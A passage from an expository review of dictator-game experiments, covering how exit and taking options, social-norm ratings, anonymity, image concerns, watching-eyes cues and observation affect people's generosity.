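The bonus is worth taking for someone who will feel obliged to give $1, but not for someone who will feel obliged to give $4. It therefore attracts people who give little or nothing, and in this example it costs $160 to raise an extra $20 for the recipients.

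All three averages come from the same 100 people, whose preferences never change. A researcher who saw only those who chose to play would find them very generous in the second case and rather mean in the third. The same problem affects any sample of people who chose to be there, such as the guests at a charity dinner or the members of a volunteer group. The direction of the bias isn't clear in advance. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023), in *Sorting of trustees*, note that voluntary participation can attract both cooperative people and those hoping to take advantage of them, and that experiments have produced mixed results.

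Like participants in ordinary dictator games, the students in the exit experiment had signed up for paid research without being told that they would have to decide whether to share, so they had no chance to stay away. Their gifts show what people do once they face someone who expects something, which may be a poor guide to what people do when they can see the request coming.

The size of a gift doesn't reliably identify the reluctant sharers either. In both studies by Dana and colleagues, the correlation between the planned gift and the decision to leave was small and not statistically significant (0.10 and 0.18).

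### Doorbells and bell-ringers

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Dana and colleagues mention a 1973 experiment by Gaertner, in which a caller with an African American accent telephoned white Americans, apparently by mistake. He would explain that he had used his last dime and ask them to call a tow truck. Liberals helped more often than conservatives if they heard the request, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

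*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports a much larger test with real fundraising. In 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of either a well-liked local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

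If people give because they enjoy it, a warning should make more of them stay in and give, and the box should make no difference. If they give because they find it hard to refuse someone on the doorstep, a warning should make fewer of them answer the door, and the box should reduce that number further.

Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box by nearly a quarter. The plain flyer had no effect on how many people gave, perhaps because some donors made sure to be home and others avoided the visit. The flyer with the box reduced the share of households that gave, by 28 percent for the hospital (from a base of 7 percent) and by 40 percent for the other charity (from 5 percent). Almost all of the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Larger gifts rose slightly, but not significantly.

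To put a price on the pressure, DellaVigna and colleagues used a penalty much like the one for disappointing a recipient. A person who gives g to a solicitor, when g_s is the smallest gift that feels acceptable, pays

S × (g_s − g)

in discomfort, where S is the strength of the pressure. The penalty is zero for gifts of g_s or more, and for anyone who isn't at the door. The researchers also needed to know how readily people change their plans to be at home, so they offered other households between nothing and $10 to answer a survey. They estimated that saying no cost a person $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity, and that half of all donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average a visit left a household worse off by $1.10 or $0.44, depending on the charity. These figures depend on the model, but the effects of the flyers come straight from the experiment.

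People may have avoided the solicitor because they disliked talking to strangers or couldn't spare the time. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that such people could have given by post or online, and only one household out of 7,668 did. That evidence is less decisive than it sounds, because posting a cheque takes some effort and people forget. But a dislike of doorstep conversation doesn't easily explain why the charities lost small gifts and no large ones.

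The results cover only a small part of charitable giving. In a survey by DellaVigna and colleagues, people reported giving an average of $26 a year at the door and $115 by mail, with answers capped at $1,000. The researchers expect their findings to apply to telephone appeals and charity banquets, but less so to requests by mail. They estimate that three-quarters of people had no altruism towards these two charities, but many of those people probably gave to other causes, so the estimate does not mean that they are selfish in general.

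Andreoni and colleagues studied a milder kind of pressure. In December 2009 they placed Salvation Army bell-ringers outside one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Some bell-ringers only rang their bells and avoided eye contact. Others looked at each shopper and said "Please give today." Over four days the researchers recorded people passing through the doors 17,622 times.

Hardly anyone avoided the silent bell-ringers, but when a bell-ringer asked for a donation, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went through another one. An earlier version of the paper by Andreoni and colleagues gives a range of 26.2 to 32.6 percent. The request also persuaded some of those who heard it, raising the number of givers and the amount given by 45 to 69 percent. Donations ranged from 30 cents a minute with one silent bell-ringer to a dollar a minute with two who asked.

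A third of all shoppers heading for that door went elsewhere. Most shoppers heading there would probably have given nothing, so many of those who went elsewhere were presumably avoiding having to say no rather than avoiding a donation. They resemble the dictators who kept all $10 and then paid a dollar to leave.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute the detour to empathy. Being asked stirs a feeling that people either relieve by giving or live with as guilt, and those who know this about themselves avoid being asked. On this view, the people who avoid the request are soft-hearted, because a purely selfish person could walk past without discomfort. They reject concern for one's image as an explanation, arguing that a silent bell-ringer offers just as good a chance to look generous. But walking past someone who has just spoken to you looks more like a refusal than walking past someone ringing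 a bell, so image could matter more when the bell-ringer speaks. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that DellaVigna and colleagues' model of social pressure could also account for their results.

The researchers acknowledge three flaws in the design. They had overlooked a third door, by the recycling area, that shoppers were also using. The 17,622 passings fell into only 16 blocks of time, the relevant sample size for comparing conditions. The original experiment also included no period without bell-ringers, so the researchers returned later and counted shoppers for four days with nobody collecting. The only replication they knew of, by Trachtman and others (2015), again found statistically significant avoidance.

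## Giving less when taking is allowed

The exit experiments let dictators leave the game. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) instead let some dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Far fewer dictators gave anything when they could also take, although nobody had to take.

### Four versions of the game

List recruited students at the University of Maryland in 2005 and put dictators and recipients in separate rooms. In the ordinary version, everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5 and could give away any amount of it in steps of 50 cents. A separate group of dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and another group could take up to $5.

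The remaining dictators could also take up to $5, but they and their recipients first spent half an hour handling mail for a charity's fundraising campaign. Dictators earned $10 for this work and recipients earned $5.

| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 |
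| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Can take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 |

At least half of the dictators who could take $5 of unearned money still left the recipient with something. When the money was earned, two-thirds neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. List suggests that people think taking money someone has worked for is worse than taking money that came from an experimenter.

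List credits an earlier experiment by Bardsley, published in 2008, with a similar result. In the closest version, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and the chance to take made them less willing to give.

### Why an unused option shouldn't matter

Suppose a dictator has $10, the recipient has $5, and the dictator can give either nothing or $1. The experimenter then adds the option of taking $1. The table shows how a dictator with an inequity aversion of β = 0.6 ranks the three options.

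| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $1 | 11 | 4 | 11 − 7β = 6.8 |
| Give nothing | 10 | 5 | 10 − 5β = 7.0 |
| Give $1 | 9 | 6 | 9 − 3β = 7.2 |

A dictator who gives the dollar pays $1 to shrink the gap between the two players by $2. Taking a dollar reverses the trade, so someone who thinks the gift is worth making should think taking is a bad deal. The curved altruism formula, U = ln x + λ ln y, leads to the same conclusion. A dictator gives the dollar only if λ is above 0.58, and anyone with a λ above 0.43 already prefers giving nothing to taking.

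A person with more unusual preferences might like taking best and so take money instead of giving it, but would still have no reason to switch from giving $1 to giving nothing.

List's averages imply that when dictators could take $1, about 10 of the 46 took it and about 20 gave nothing. The share giving nothing therefore rose from 29 to about 43 percent, whereas fixed preferences would have kept it level or lowered it. With so few dictators, that rise could be chance, but the fall in the share who gave something, from 71 to 35 percent, is statistically significant. Fixed preferences could explain that fall only if many people who give money to a stranger would rather take money from that stranger.

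### A larger test in Denmark

A student playing the dictator may be unsure whose money the experimenter has handed out. Being allowed to take the recipient's share could suggest that the whole sum belongs to the dictator. If so, the option to take would change people's beliefs about ownership and not how much they care about others.

In *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation online with 430 dictators from the general Danish population, aged 21 to 84. The dictator started with 200 kroner and the recipient with 100, about $50 in total. Some dictators could give up to 100 kroner, while others could give or take up to 100. In half of the groups, each player had first earned 150 kroner by counting orange cells in a grid, so they had an equal claim to the money.

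| | Gave something, giving only | Gave something, taking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned money | 73.9% | 33.9% |
| Equal pay for equal work | 70.8% | 35.6% |

The taking option had almost the same effect whether or not people had worked for the money, so confusion about ownership does not explain it. The effect did not differ significantly by sex, age or education.

These results make List's earned-money version harder to interpret. His dictators received twice as much as the recipients for the same job, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that people may disagree about who then deserves what. Some of List's dictators may have left the money alone because they accepted the unequal pay as fair. In Denmark, where the pay was equal, working for the money changed very little.

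The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With similar menus, 10 percent of List's students gave something, compared with 34 percent of the Danish adults. Engel's meta-study found no significant effect of taking options, but Zhang and Ortmann traced that result to how he coded the studies. Their own replication found an effect that was statistically significant and large enough to matter economically.

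### Measuring kindness from the most selfish option

Dictators may judge how kind they are being by comparing their choice with the most selfish one available. If so, a dictator who could have taken a dollar but didn't would already consider that kind.

List's first two averages fit this idea surprisingly well. When dictators could only give, they gave up an average of $1.33. When they could also take $1, they again gave up $1.33, a 33-cent gift plus the dollar they could have taken. But when they could take $5, they gave up $2.52. The Danish dictators with unearned money gave up 29 kroner when they could only give and 79 when they could also take. People seem to treat not taking as a kindness, but they take less than this idea alone would predict.

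Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, ran an experiment that helps explain why. In their standard game, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In their "bully" game, both started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both games allowed the same final divisions of the money, so the most selfish choice in each left the recipient with nothing.

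Recipients ended up with an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. The averages should have been the same if not taking were equivalent to giving. Dictators were apparently more reluctant to take $3 from someone who had $5 than to give only $2 to someone who had nothing, although both choices leave $8 for the dictator and $2 for the recipient.

The option to take can therefore make dictators more or less selfish. Keeping everything became easier to justify when List added taking to a game in which dictators already had more than recipients, but selfishness became harder to justify when dictators had to take money to get more than half, as in the bully game.

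### Paying people to agree on what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber measured these judgements without inferring them from what dictators did. They described the games to 199 people who never played them, and asked these people to rate every possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters later drew one choice at random and paid $5 or $10 to anyone who had given it the most common rating in their session.

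The payment rewards raters for predicting what others will say, whatever their own opinion. They could agree on anything, such as always ticking the first box, but Krupka and Weber assume that a shared sense of right and wrong is the most obvious thing to agree on.

They scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them. Giving nothing scored −0.75 in List's ordinary game and −0.26 when the dictator could also take $1. Small gifts up to $1.50 also received significantly better ratings when taking was allowed, while the ratings for gifts of $2.50 or more hardly changed.

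In the bully game, ratings moved the other way. Ending up with $8 scored −0.44 if the dictator had given $2 and −0.67 if the dictator had taken $3. An equal split scored about 0.9 in both games. Krupka and Weber inferred that more people would split the money equally in the bully game, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything, since taking a little less would hardly improve their rating.

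Another 106 students then played the two games as dictators, alone in a hallway with envelopes of cash, and both predictions held. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 17 percent split the money equally in the standard game and 37 percent in the bully game. Among those who left the recipient with less than half, the share who left nothing rose from 40 to 52 percent.

### One weight for several menus

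Krupka and Weber put the ratings into a utility function with a weight for money and a weight for appropriateness:

U = b·x + γ·N

Here x is the dictator's payoff, N is the average rating of the choice, b is the weight on money, and γ is the weight on doing what others consider appropriate. The recipient's payoff is not in the formula, so the recipient matters only through the ratings. Krupka and Weber assume that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^U, so people are more likely to choose options with higher U but don't always do so.

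For List's data, they estimate b at 1.46 and γ at 1.94. When dictators can take $1, the rating of giving nothing rises by 0.49, which is worth about 65 cents to a dictator (0.49 × 1.94/1.46). The odds of giving nothing rather than choosing any option whose rating hasn't changed are multiplied by about 2.6 (e^(0.49 × 1.94)). The formula can therefore produce a large drop in giving without any change in what people care about.

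The formula doesn't fit perfectly. It predicts that more people will take the dollar than give nothing, but List's averages imply the reverse. When Krupka and Weber allowed γ to differ between List's two menus, the difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 dictators this was a weak test. Within the margin of error, γ could have fallen by as much as 1.8, almost to zero, or risen by as much as 0.5.

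They also compared weights across experiments, including one in which dictators could leave quietly with the full $10. Raters scored leaving at −0.07, compared with −0.82 for staying and keeping everything. The last two columns show 2γ/b, the amount of money the average dictator would give up to do something very appropriate instead of very inappropriate.

| Games | Money to divide | γ | Price of appropriateness | Share of the money |
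|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and bully | $10 | 1.86 | $5.66 | 57% |
| With and without a free exit | $10 | 2.30 | $5.68 | 57% |
| List's, with and without taking $1 | $5 | 1.94 | $2.67 | 53% |

The price in dollars is about half as large in List's games, where there was half as much money to divide, so it barely changes as a share of the money. The differences in the weights are not statistically significant, but Krupka and Weber acknowledge that weights from the $10 games predict too much fairness in the $5 games. They expect much larger stakes would also require different weights.

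Still, the weights from the standard and bully games correctly predicted the direction of the changes when List added taking and when dictators could leave. Weights from these experiments also predicted that many dictators would stay ignorant in the hidden-information game. A fixed altruism weight predicts neither these changes nor the choice to stay ignorant.

The weights describe groups rather than individuals. Each of List's dictators saw only one menu, so the average γ could be similar in two groups even if a person's γ changed from one situation to the next. Using the formula in a new situation also requires collecting new ratings first.

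### Hints from the experimenter

List explains his results by arguing that the menu of options changes what dictators think they are supposed to do. In an ordinary dictator game, someone in authority hands out money and then asks whether the dictator would like to share it, which makes giving nothing feel like the wrong answer. When taking money is also an option, giving nothing looks acceptable.

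This raises the problem of experimenter demand, in which participants do what they think the researcher wants. If demand explains most giving in the laboratory, dictator games reveal little about how people treat each other elsewhere.

Some simple versions of this explanation don't fit the data. When dictators could give or take up to $5, the median dictator took $4.50, whereas choices would have clustered around zero if dictators had treated the middle of the range as a hint about what was normal. In the Danish experiment, which was double-blind and had no experimenter in the room, at least half of the dictators who could take unearned money took none, although List had suspected that nearly everyone would take the full $5 if the experiment were completely anonymous and suitably worded.

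Anonymous participants can still guess what the researchers want. The Danish instructions told dictators that the extra 100 kroner was provisionally theirs and asked what portion, if any, they would transfer. Someone reading this alone at home could conclude that the researchers expected a gift.

Krupka and Weber's ratings can't separate experimenter demand from social norms either, because raters read the same menus and could pick up the same hints. The distinction matters for predicting behaviour outside the laboratory, where the experimenter's hints are gone but social norms still apply and vary between situations. Krupka and Weber give the example of people who tip at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant.

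Some evidence suggests that Krupka and Weber's method can detect everyday norms like this. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied it to tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries. Krupka and Weber, citing an earlier version of that work, report that foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country.

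### Whether the ratings follow behaviour

Raters might simply predict what most dictators will do and call it appropriate. The formula would then use behaviour to explain behaviour.

Krupka and Weber reply that the ratings look nothing like a forecast of what dictators will do. In the standard game, 83 percent of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only about one in six dictators chose it. The ratings predict choices only when the formula also includes a desire for money. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in another paper titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. They found that the person's role made no difference. If people adjusted their ratings to excuse their own choices, dictators should have been more lenient than recipients.

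This evidence makes it unlikely that the ratings are just predictions or excuses, but it doesn't prove that norms cause the choices. Krupka and Weber changed the ratings only by changing the game, which could have affected dictators in other ways. Their raters also judged several games in a row, which may have drawn attention to the differences between the games.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the ratings of the standard and bully games with 751 American adults, each of whom saw only one game. They again rated taking as less appropriate than giving when the final payoffs were the same. But nearly half the people using the matching method misunderstood the task at first, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those who gave their own view of what was socially appropriate.

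Asking people directly also revealed a larger difference between the two games than the matching method did, and those ratings predicted the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators slightly better. Huffman and colleagues suggest that guessing other people's guesses makes the answers less precise, so the matching method may understate how much norms change from one game to another. They would be more cautious about using direct questions when people disagree about what is right, because respondents might give the answer that makes them look good.

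## Being seen by others

A dictator with a stable fairness preference should give the same amount whether or not anyone can find out who gave it. Economists have tested this by hiding dictators' choices more and more thoroughly, while psychologists have mostly added observers or just pictures of eyes.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that being known to the experimenter explained much of the dictators' giving (*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, 1991 working paper, published as a journal article in 1994). Dictators might not want the experimenter to think they are greedy, or might worry about missing out on later paid experiments.

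Their double-blind procedure used two rooms, one with 15 people and the other with 14. One person in the first room acted as monitor. The other 14 went one at a time to the back of the room with an unmarked envelope and opened it inside a large cardboard box, where nobody else could see the contents. Twelve of the envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips. The dictator kept any ten of these and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so that every envelope felt equally thick. The other two envelopes held only blank slips, so a recipient who got no money couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept it or had never had any. The monitor then took the envelopes to the second room, handed them out and recorded the contents without names.

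Of the 36 dictators in Hoffman and colleagues' three sessions, two-thirds gave nothing and 84 percent gave a dollar or less. Two gave half, and one gave $9. In Forsythe and colleagues' ordinary dictator game, only about 20 percent gave nothing. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mainly because of what others may think of them, and little because of a private taste for fairness.

The two experiments differed in more than anonymity, however. Forsythe and colleagues told participants that the $10 had been "provisionally allocated to each pair", which suggests that part of it already belongs to the recipient. The double-blind instructions left that phrase out. Participants may also have inferred from the boxes and blank slips that the researchers expected them to keep the money.

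Another of Hoffman and colleagues' treatments shows how much such details can matter. Dictators earned their role by doing well in a quiz, and the instructions described the game as a sale in which the dictator named the price. The experimenter could see who chose what, yet only 4 percent gave $4 and nobody gave $5. Giving was somewhat higher than in the double-blind game, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09).

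Later double-blind experiments also found much more giving. Franzen and Pointner (2013), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, used a similar procedure in Cologne with vouchers and coloured envelopes. The 27 students whose results they report gave an average of €2.51 out of €10, and a third gave nothing. Gifts from the other 249 participants did not differ significantly from these. In the double-blind Danish experiment, about 74 percent of dictators gave something when their money was unearned and they couldn't take any from the recipient. Hiding choices from the experimenter therefore doesn't reliably stop people from giving.

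Participants may not entirely trust such procedures, though. Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, tried to make the anonymity more convincing with the randomized response technique, which adds random noise so that no single answer is conclusive (Thielmann, Heck and Hilbig, *Anonymity and incentives*). In a simple version, each person tosses a coin in private, keeps everything on heads and decides freely on tails. Someone who keeps everything may just have tossed heads, but researchers can still estimate how people behave as a group. If 80 percent keep everything, about 50 of those 80 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 30 from people who tossed tails, so about 60 percent of those who could decide freely kept everything.

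In two experiments with 290 participants, the technique reduced giving to "negligible amounts" compared with the standard double-blind game. Franzen and Pointner took this as evidence that people are close to selfish when they really believe that nobody can identify their choice. That conclusion may be too strong, because a random device that instructs some people to keep the money may also make keeping it seem normal.

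It also matters which observer the procedure excludes. Winking points out in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* that recipients in anonymous games often know what the other player did, but not who that player was. In real life, when people act privately, usually nobody else knows what they did. He found that telling recipients what the dictator had decided made little difference to how much dictators gave. This counts somewhat against the idea that dictators give mainly to avoid disappointing the recipient, and fits better with concern about an observer who can identify them.

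### Why people give exactly half

*Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) starts with a different puzzle. Typically, 20 to 30 percent of dictators give exactly half, and hardly anyone gives more. Gifts slightly below half are often less common than smaller ones.

Neither version of inequity aversion accounts for this pattern. Fehr and Schmidt's original formula can produce equal splits but not partial gifts. Their modified version, in which the penalty for being ahead grows faster than the lead itself, allows partial gifts but no longer predicts a cluster at equal splits.

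A simple example shows why. Suppose a dictator has $10, gives g dollars, and has the utility function

U = (10 − g) − t(5 − g)²

where t is how much the dictator cares about fairness. The best gift is 5 − 1/(2t) dollars, or zero if t is below 0.1. That is $4 for t = 0.5 and $4.50 for t = 1. Even a dictator with t = 5 gives only $4.90. Close to an equal split, giving another cent still costs a cent but hardly makes the outcome any fairer.

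Andreoni and Bernheim's solution is that people also like others to think that they are fair. Their utility function is

U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½)

Here x is the share of the money that the dictator gives, and m is the dictator's social image, the extent to which observers believe the dictator is fair-minded. F increases with both the money kept and the social image. G is highest at an equal split and falls gradually on either side. The value of t differs from person to person, and observers can't see it, so they have to infer it from the gift.

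Dictators know that observers will judge from the gift how much they care about fairness. Someone who cares about fairness therefore gives a little more than they would in private, to avoid looking like a person who cares less. People who care more (those with a higher t) then have to give even more to stand out from them. The example above shows why gifts stop rising at half.

| Change in the gift | Cost to a dictator with t = 0.5 | Cost to a dictator with t = 1 |
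|---|---|---|
| From $4 to $5 | $0.50 | $0 |
| From $5 to $6 | $1.50 | $2.00 |

A fairer dictator is less reluctant than a less fair one to raise a gift from $4 to $5, so the increase is good evidence of fairness. But the fairer dictator is more reluctant to go from $5 to $6, because that creates a new inequality, so giving more than half is no sign of greater fairness. People who want to look as fair as possible therefore all give half.

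The model also explains why few people give slightly less than half. A dictator with t = 0.5 would gain about 22 cents in utility by giving $4.75 instead of $5, but would no longer look like one of the people who split equally. Anyone who cares much about their image would rather give the $5.

If people care more about their image, the cluster of equal splits should grow. This prediction fits the small gifts in Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind game. It also fits an experiment by Bohnet and Frey (1999), which Andreoni and Bernheim cite, where equal splits were far more common when dictators and recipients faced each other. No dictator in that condition kept everything, but the players were taking the same course and could expect to meet again.

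The model predicts a cluster of people who give nothing only if some people don't care at all about fairness or some don't care at all about their image. It also has many equilibria, or self-consistent combinations of gifts and beliefs about givers. To narrow them down to one, Andreoni and Bernheim had to make an assumption about how observers would interpret gifts that nobody is expected to make. They acknowledge that experiments on other games have cast doubt on such assumptions.

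### Letting chance take the blame

Andreoni and Bernheim then tested the model with a game in which dictators could pass off a selfish choice as chance. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison divided $20, and at the end everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much their recipients got. Sometimes chance decided the split instead. In one version of the game, the recipient then got either $1 or $19, with equal probability. In the other, the amounts were $0 and $20. Everyone knew how likely chance was to decide, but the audience couldn't tell whether it had decided a particular pair's split.

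Each dictator made choices with chance deciding the outcome 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time, and chose only when they knew the choice would count. A dictator who cares only about the payoffs should give the same amount in every case, since chance can no longer affect the outcome by the time they choose. The results for the $1 version were very different.

| Gift out of $20 | Chance never decides | Chance decides 75% of the time |
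|---|---|---|
| $10 | 69% | 34% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $0 | 17% | 10% |

Among the 29 dictators in this version, equal splits fell from 20 to 10 and gifts of $1 rose from 1 to 14. Most of those who gave $1 could have kept that dollar too, but the audience would have known that they had chosen to give nothing. They gave up a dollar so that their small gift could be put down to bad luck, much as dictators in the exit experiment gave up a dollar to leave unnoticed.

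When chance could impose $0 instead, nobody ever gave $1. Of the 30 dictators in that version, 57 percent split equally and 30 percent gave nothing when the probability that chance would decide was zero. As that probability rose, equal splits became rarer and more dictators gave nothing. With both versions combined, the changes were significant from zero to 25 percent and from 25 to 50 percent, but not from 50 to 75 percent.

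The $1 version let dictators hide a selfish choice fairly well. When chance decided 75 percent of the time, it imposed $1 on 37.5 percent of pairs. Dictators decided for the other 25 percent of pairs, and 48 percent of them chose $1, which adds another 12 percent of all pairs. Someone who saw a recipient get $1 and blamed chance would therefore be right about three times in four.

These changes are too large for a single altruism weight to explain. Under the curved altruism formula, U = ln x + λ ln y, a dictator who gives $10 out of $20 has a λ of 1, while one who gives $1 has a λ of about 0.05. Every dictator played with all four probabilities, so the results can't be due to one group having more selfish people than another.

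The wish to preserve a good self-image may explain much of the ignorance in the hidden-information experiment, but it explains less here. These dictators knew that they, and not chance, had decided, even if they could fool the audience. Seeing chance hand out $1 may still have made that amount seem more acceptable, just as a taking option makes giving nothing look better. This could have affected dictators' choices even if nobody had been watching.

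Ten of the 29 dictators still split equally when a selfish choice was easiest to hide. Some may have wanted a fair outcome, and others may have worried about the one-in-four chance that a $1 gift was deliberate. We can't tell these motives apart because the experiment had no condition without an audience.

Shaw, Montinari and colleagues (2012), in *Children Develop a Veil of Fairness*, separated being fair from looking fair more neatly by giving the observer the wrong facts. In their first experiment, 60 children aged six to eight each took part in one of three conditions. In one, the child and an absent child had two erasers each, and the experimenter asked the child whether to give them a fifth eraser or throw it away. Taking it would leave the other child with fewer.

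In another condition, the experimenter gave the child only one eraser and then left the room. While she was gone, an accomplice slipped the child a second one and asked the child not to tell the experimenter. The child then faced the same choice as before, but the experimenter thought that the child had one eraser and that an extra one would make things equal. Across this experiment and a follow-up, most children chose fairly when the experimenter knew the facts, and fewer did when they could take more and still look fair to her. The researchers also ran a version in which the experimenter was wrong about another child's erasers, to check that the secrecy itself hadn't caused the difference.

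In a third experiment, children aged six to eleven assigned a good and a bad prize to themselves and another child, either by choosing or by tossing a coin in private. Older children were much more likely to toss the coin, but they were just as likely as younger ones to end up with the good prize. Children who tossed the coin reported winning more often than expected by chance.

### Pictures of eyes

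In *Nobody's watching?*, Haley and Fessler (2005) tested whether merely reminding people of being watched would make them more generous. People gave more in a dictator game when the computer screen showed stylised eyes. *“Watching Eyes” Triggers Third-Party Punishment* (2021) credits this study with first demonstrating the effect.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. For most of human history, a pair of eyes nearby meant that someone could see what you did and tell others, so people may respond to eyes automatically, even when they know the eyes are only a picture. If so, double-blind procedures might not remove the sense of being watched, and small details of a laboratory could affect how generous people appear.

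Other studies soon reported similar effects outside the laboratory. *Do Images of ‘Watching Eyes’ Induce Behaviour That Is More Pro-Social or More Normative?* (Bateson, Callow and colleagues, 2013) lists experiments in which pictures of eyes made people more likely to pay for drinks at an honesty box and less likely to leave litter or steal bicycles.

The claim that artificial surveillance cues increase generosity has not held up well. Northover and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, combined the available experiments in two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and found no evidence that the cues increased the amount people gave or made them more likely to give anything. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) had already reported no effect of several such cues on online workers'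 donations to charity.

Watching eyes might affect only some people, which would make the average effect hard to detect. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier finding that less generous people respond more strongly to signs of observation. They found no watching-eyes effect.

Pictures of eyes may still discourage people from breaking rules. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* (2020) cites a separate meta-analysis in which such pictures reliably reduced antisocial behaviour. This doesn't contradict Northover and colleagues, because most people agree that stealing a bicycle is wrong, while it is far less clear that someone given $10 in an experiment owes half of it to a stranger.

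*Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) suggests that the recipient also matters. People who imagined eyes watching them gave more to a charity but not to a stranger. The recipient in a dictator game is usually a stranger, so this is another reason to doubt that pictures of eyes have much influence on the results. One positive study is not enough to outweigh the earlier failures, though.

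### Real observers

A picture of eyes can't damage anyone's reputation, so we can infer little about the effect of a real observer from its failure to make people generous. In *Does observability affect prosociality?*, Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers, covering 788,164 participants, to measure how being observed affects behaviour that benefits others. They found a small positive effect (r = 0.141, 95 percent confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175).

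If half of all participants had an observer and half of all participants acted generously, a correlation of 0.141 would mean that about 57 percent of those with an observer acted generously, compared with about 43 percent of the others. This is a noticeable difference between groups, but observation explains only about 2 percent of the variation between individuals.

The average also hides large differences between studies. Bradley and colleagues found stronger effects in the following conditions:

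- An observer was actually present and did nothing but watch, whereas in other studies participants only had the impression that someone was watching.
- Choices had real consequences.
- The study took place in a laboratory, as opposed to online or in the field.
- Participants made repeated decisions.
- Participants faced a social dilemma, in which everyone does best if all cooperate but each person gains by holding back, and not a bargaining game.

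The stronger effect of real observers is consistent with the weak evidence that pictures of eyes affect behaviour. The larger effects in laboratory studies suggest that such studies overestimate how much an audience matters in everyday life. But the studies being compared differ in many ways. For example, laboratory experiments may show larger effects because their observers are harder to ignore, rather than because laboratories make people more sensitive to observation.

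One careful experiment met most of these conditions and still found no support for an effect. In *Green when seen?*, Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020) had participants choose repeatedly between finishing a laboratory session sooner and wasting less electricity from a bank of LED lights. Both the choices and the observers were real. The study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before any data were collected, so a null result was as likely to be published as a positive one. Saving electricity isn't the same as sharing money with a person, and people may disagree about whether it makes someone look good. Still, the result shows that adding an observer isn't always enough to make people behave better.

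An audience can also affect what people do next. Psychologists call it moral licensing when someone behaves well and then allows themselves to behave worse. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, tested whether reputation could explain when this happens, and found that the strength of the effect depends on whether someone is observing. A person who has just been generous in public may feel that their reputation can survive a selfish choice. If so, observation could make the first choice look unusually kind and the second unusually selfish, and neither would be a good guide to how much the person cares about others.

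### People who don't know they are in an experiment

People in a laboratory know that a researcher will study what they do, no matter how well the procedure hides their names. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, tested what people do without that knowledge. In Las Vegas, a stranger gave people casino chips that they could share with another stranger nearby. None of the people who thought the situation was real shared any chips.

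This result makes it hard to treat the 28 percent that dictators give on average as a measure of everyday generosity. The people in Las Vegas had no researcher to impress, and nobody had asked them to divide the money.

These people may still have cared about others. People seldom share good luck with a stranger nearby, and offering to do so might have seemed odd. The other person had no particular need for the money and no reason to expect any. The same people might have given generously to a friend or a charity. The study removed the known researcher and the request to share, but the people were still in public, where others could see them.

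People can behave well towards strangers without knowing that they are being studied. Franzen and Pointner delivered apparently misdirected letters to the 27 people in the Cologne experiment, all of whom lived alone. Each letter contained €10 and seemed to come from a grandmother congratulating her grandchild on good school grades. Fourteen of the 27 sent the letter on with the money, although they could have kept it without anyone they knew finding out. None gave any sign of realising that the letter was part of an experiment.

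Franzen and Pointner also describe a study by Stoop (2012) that directly tested whether the laboratory makes a difference. In the Dutch city of Tilburg, Stoop gave similar letters to students in a laboratory and to ordinary citizens in a laboratory and at home, and put others in the mailboxes of randomly chosen households. About half the letters in each group came back. People were apparently no more honest when they knew they were in an experiment.

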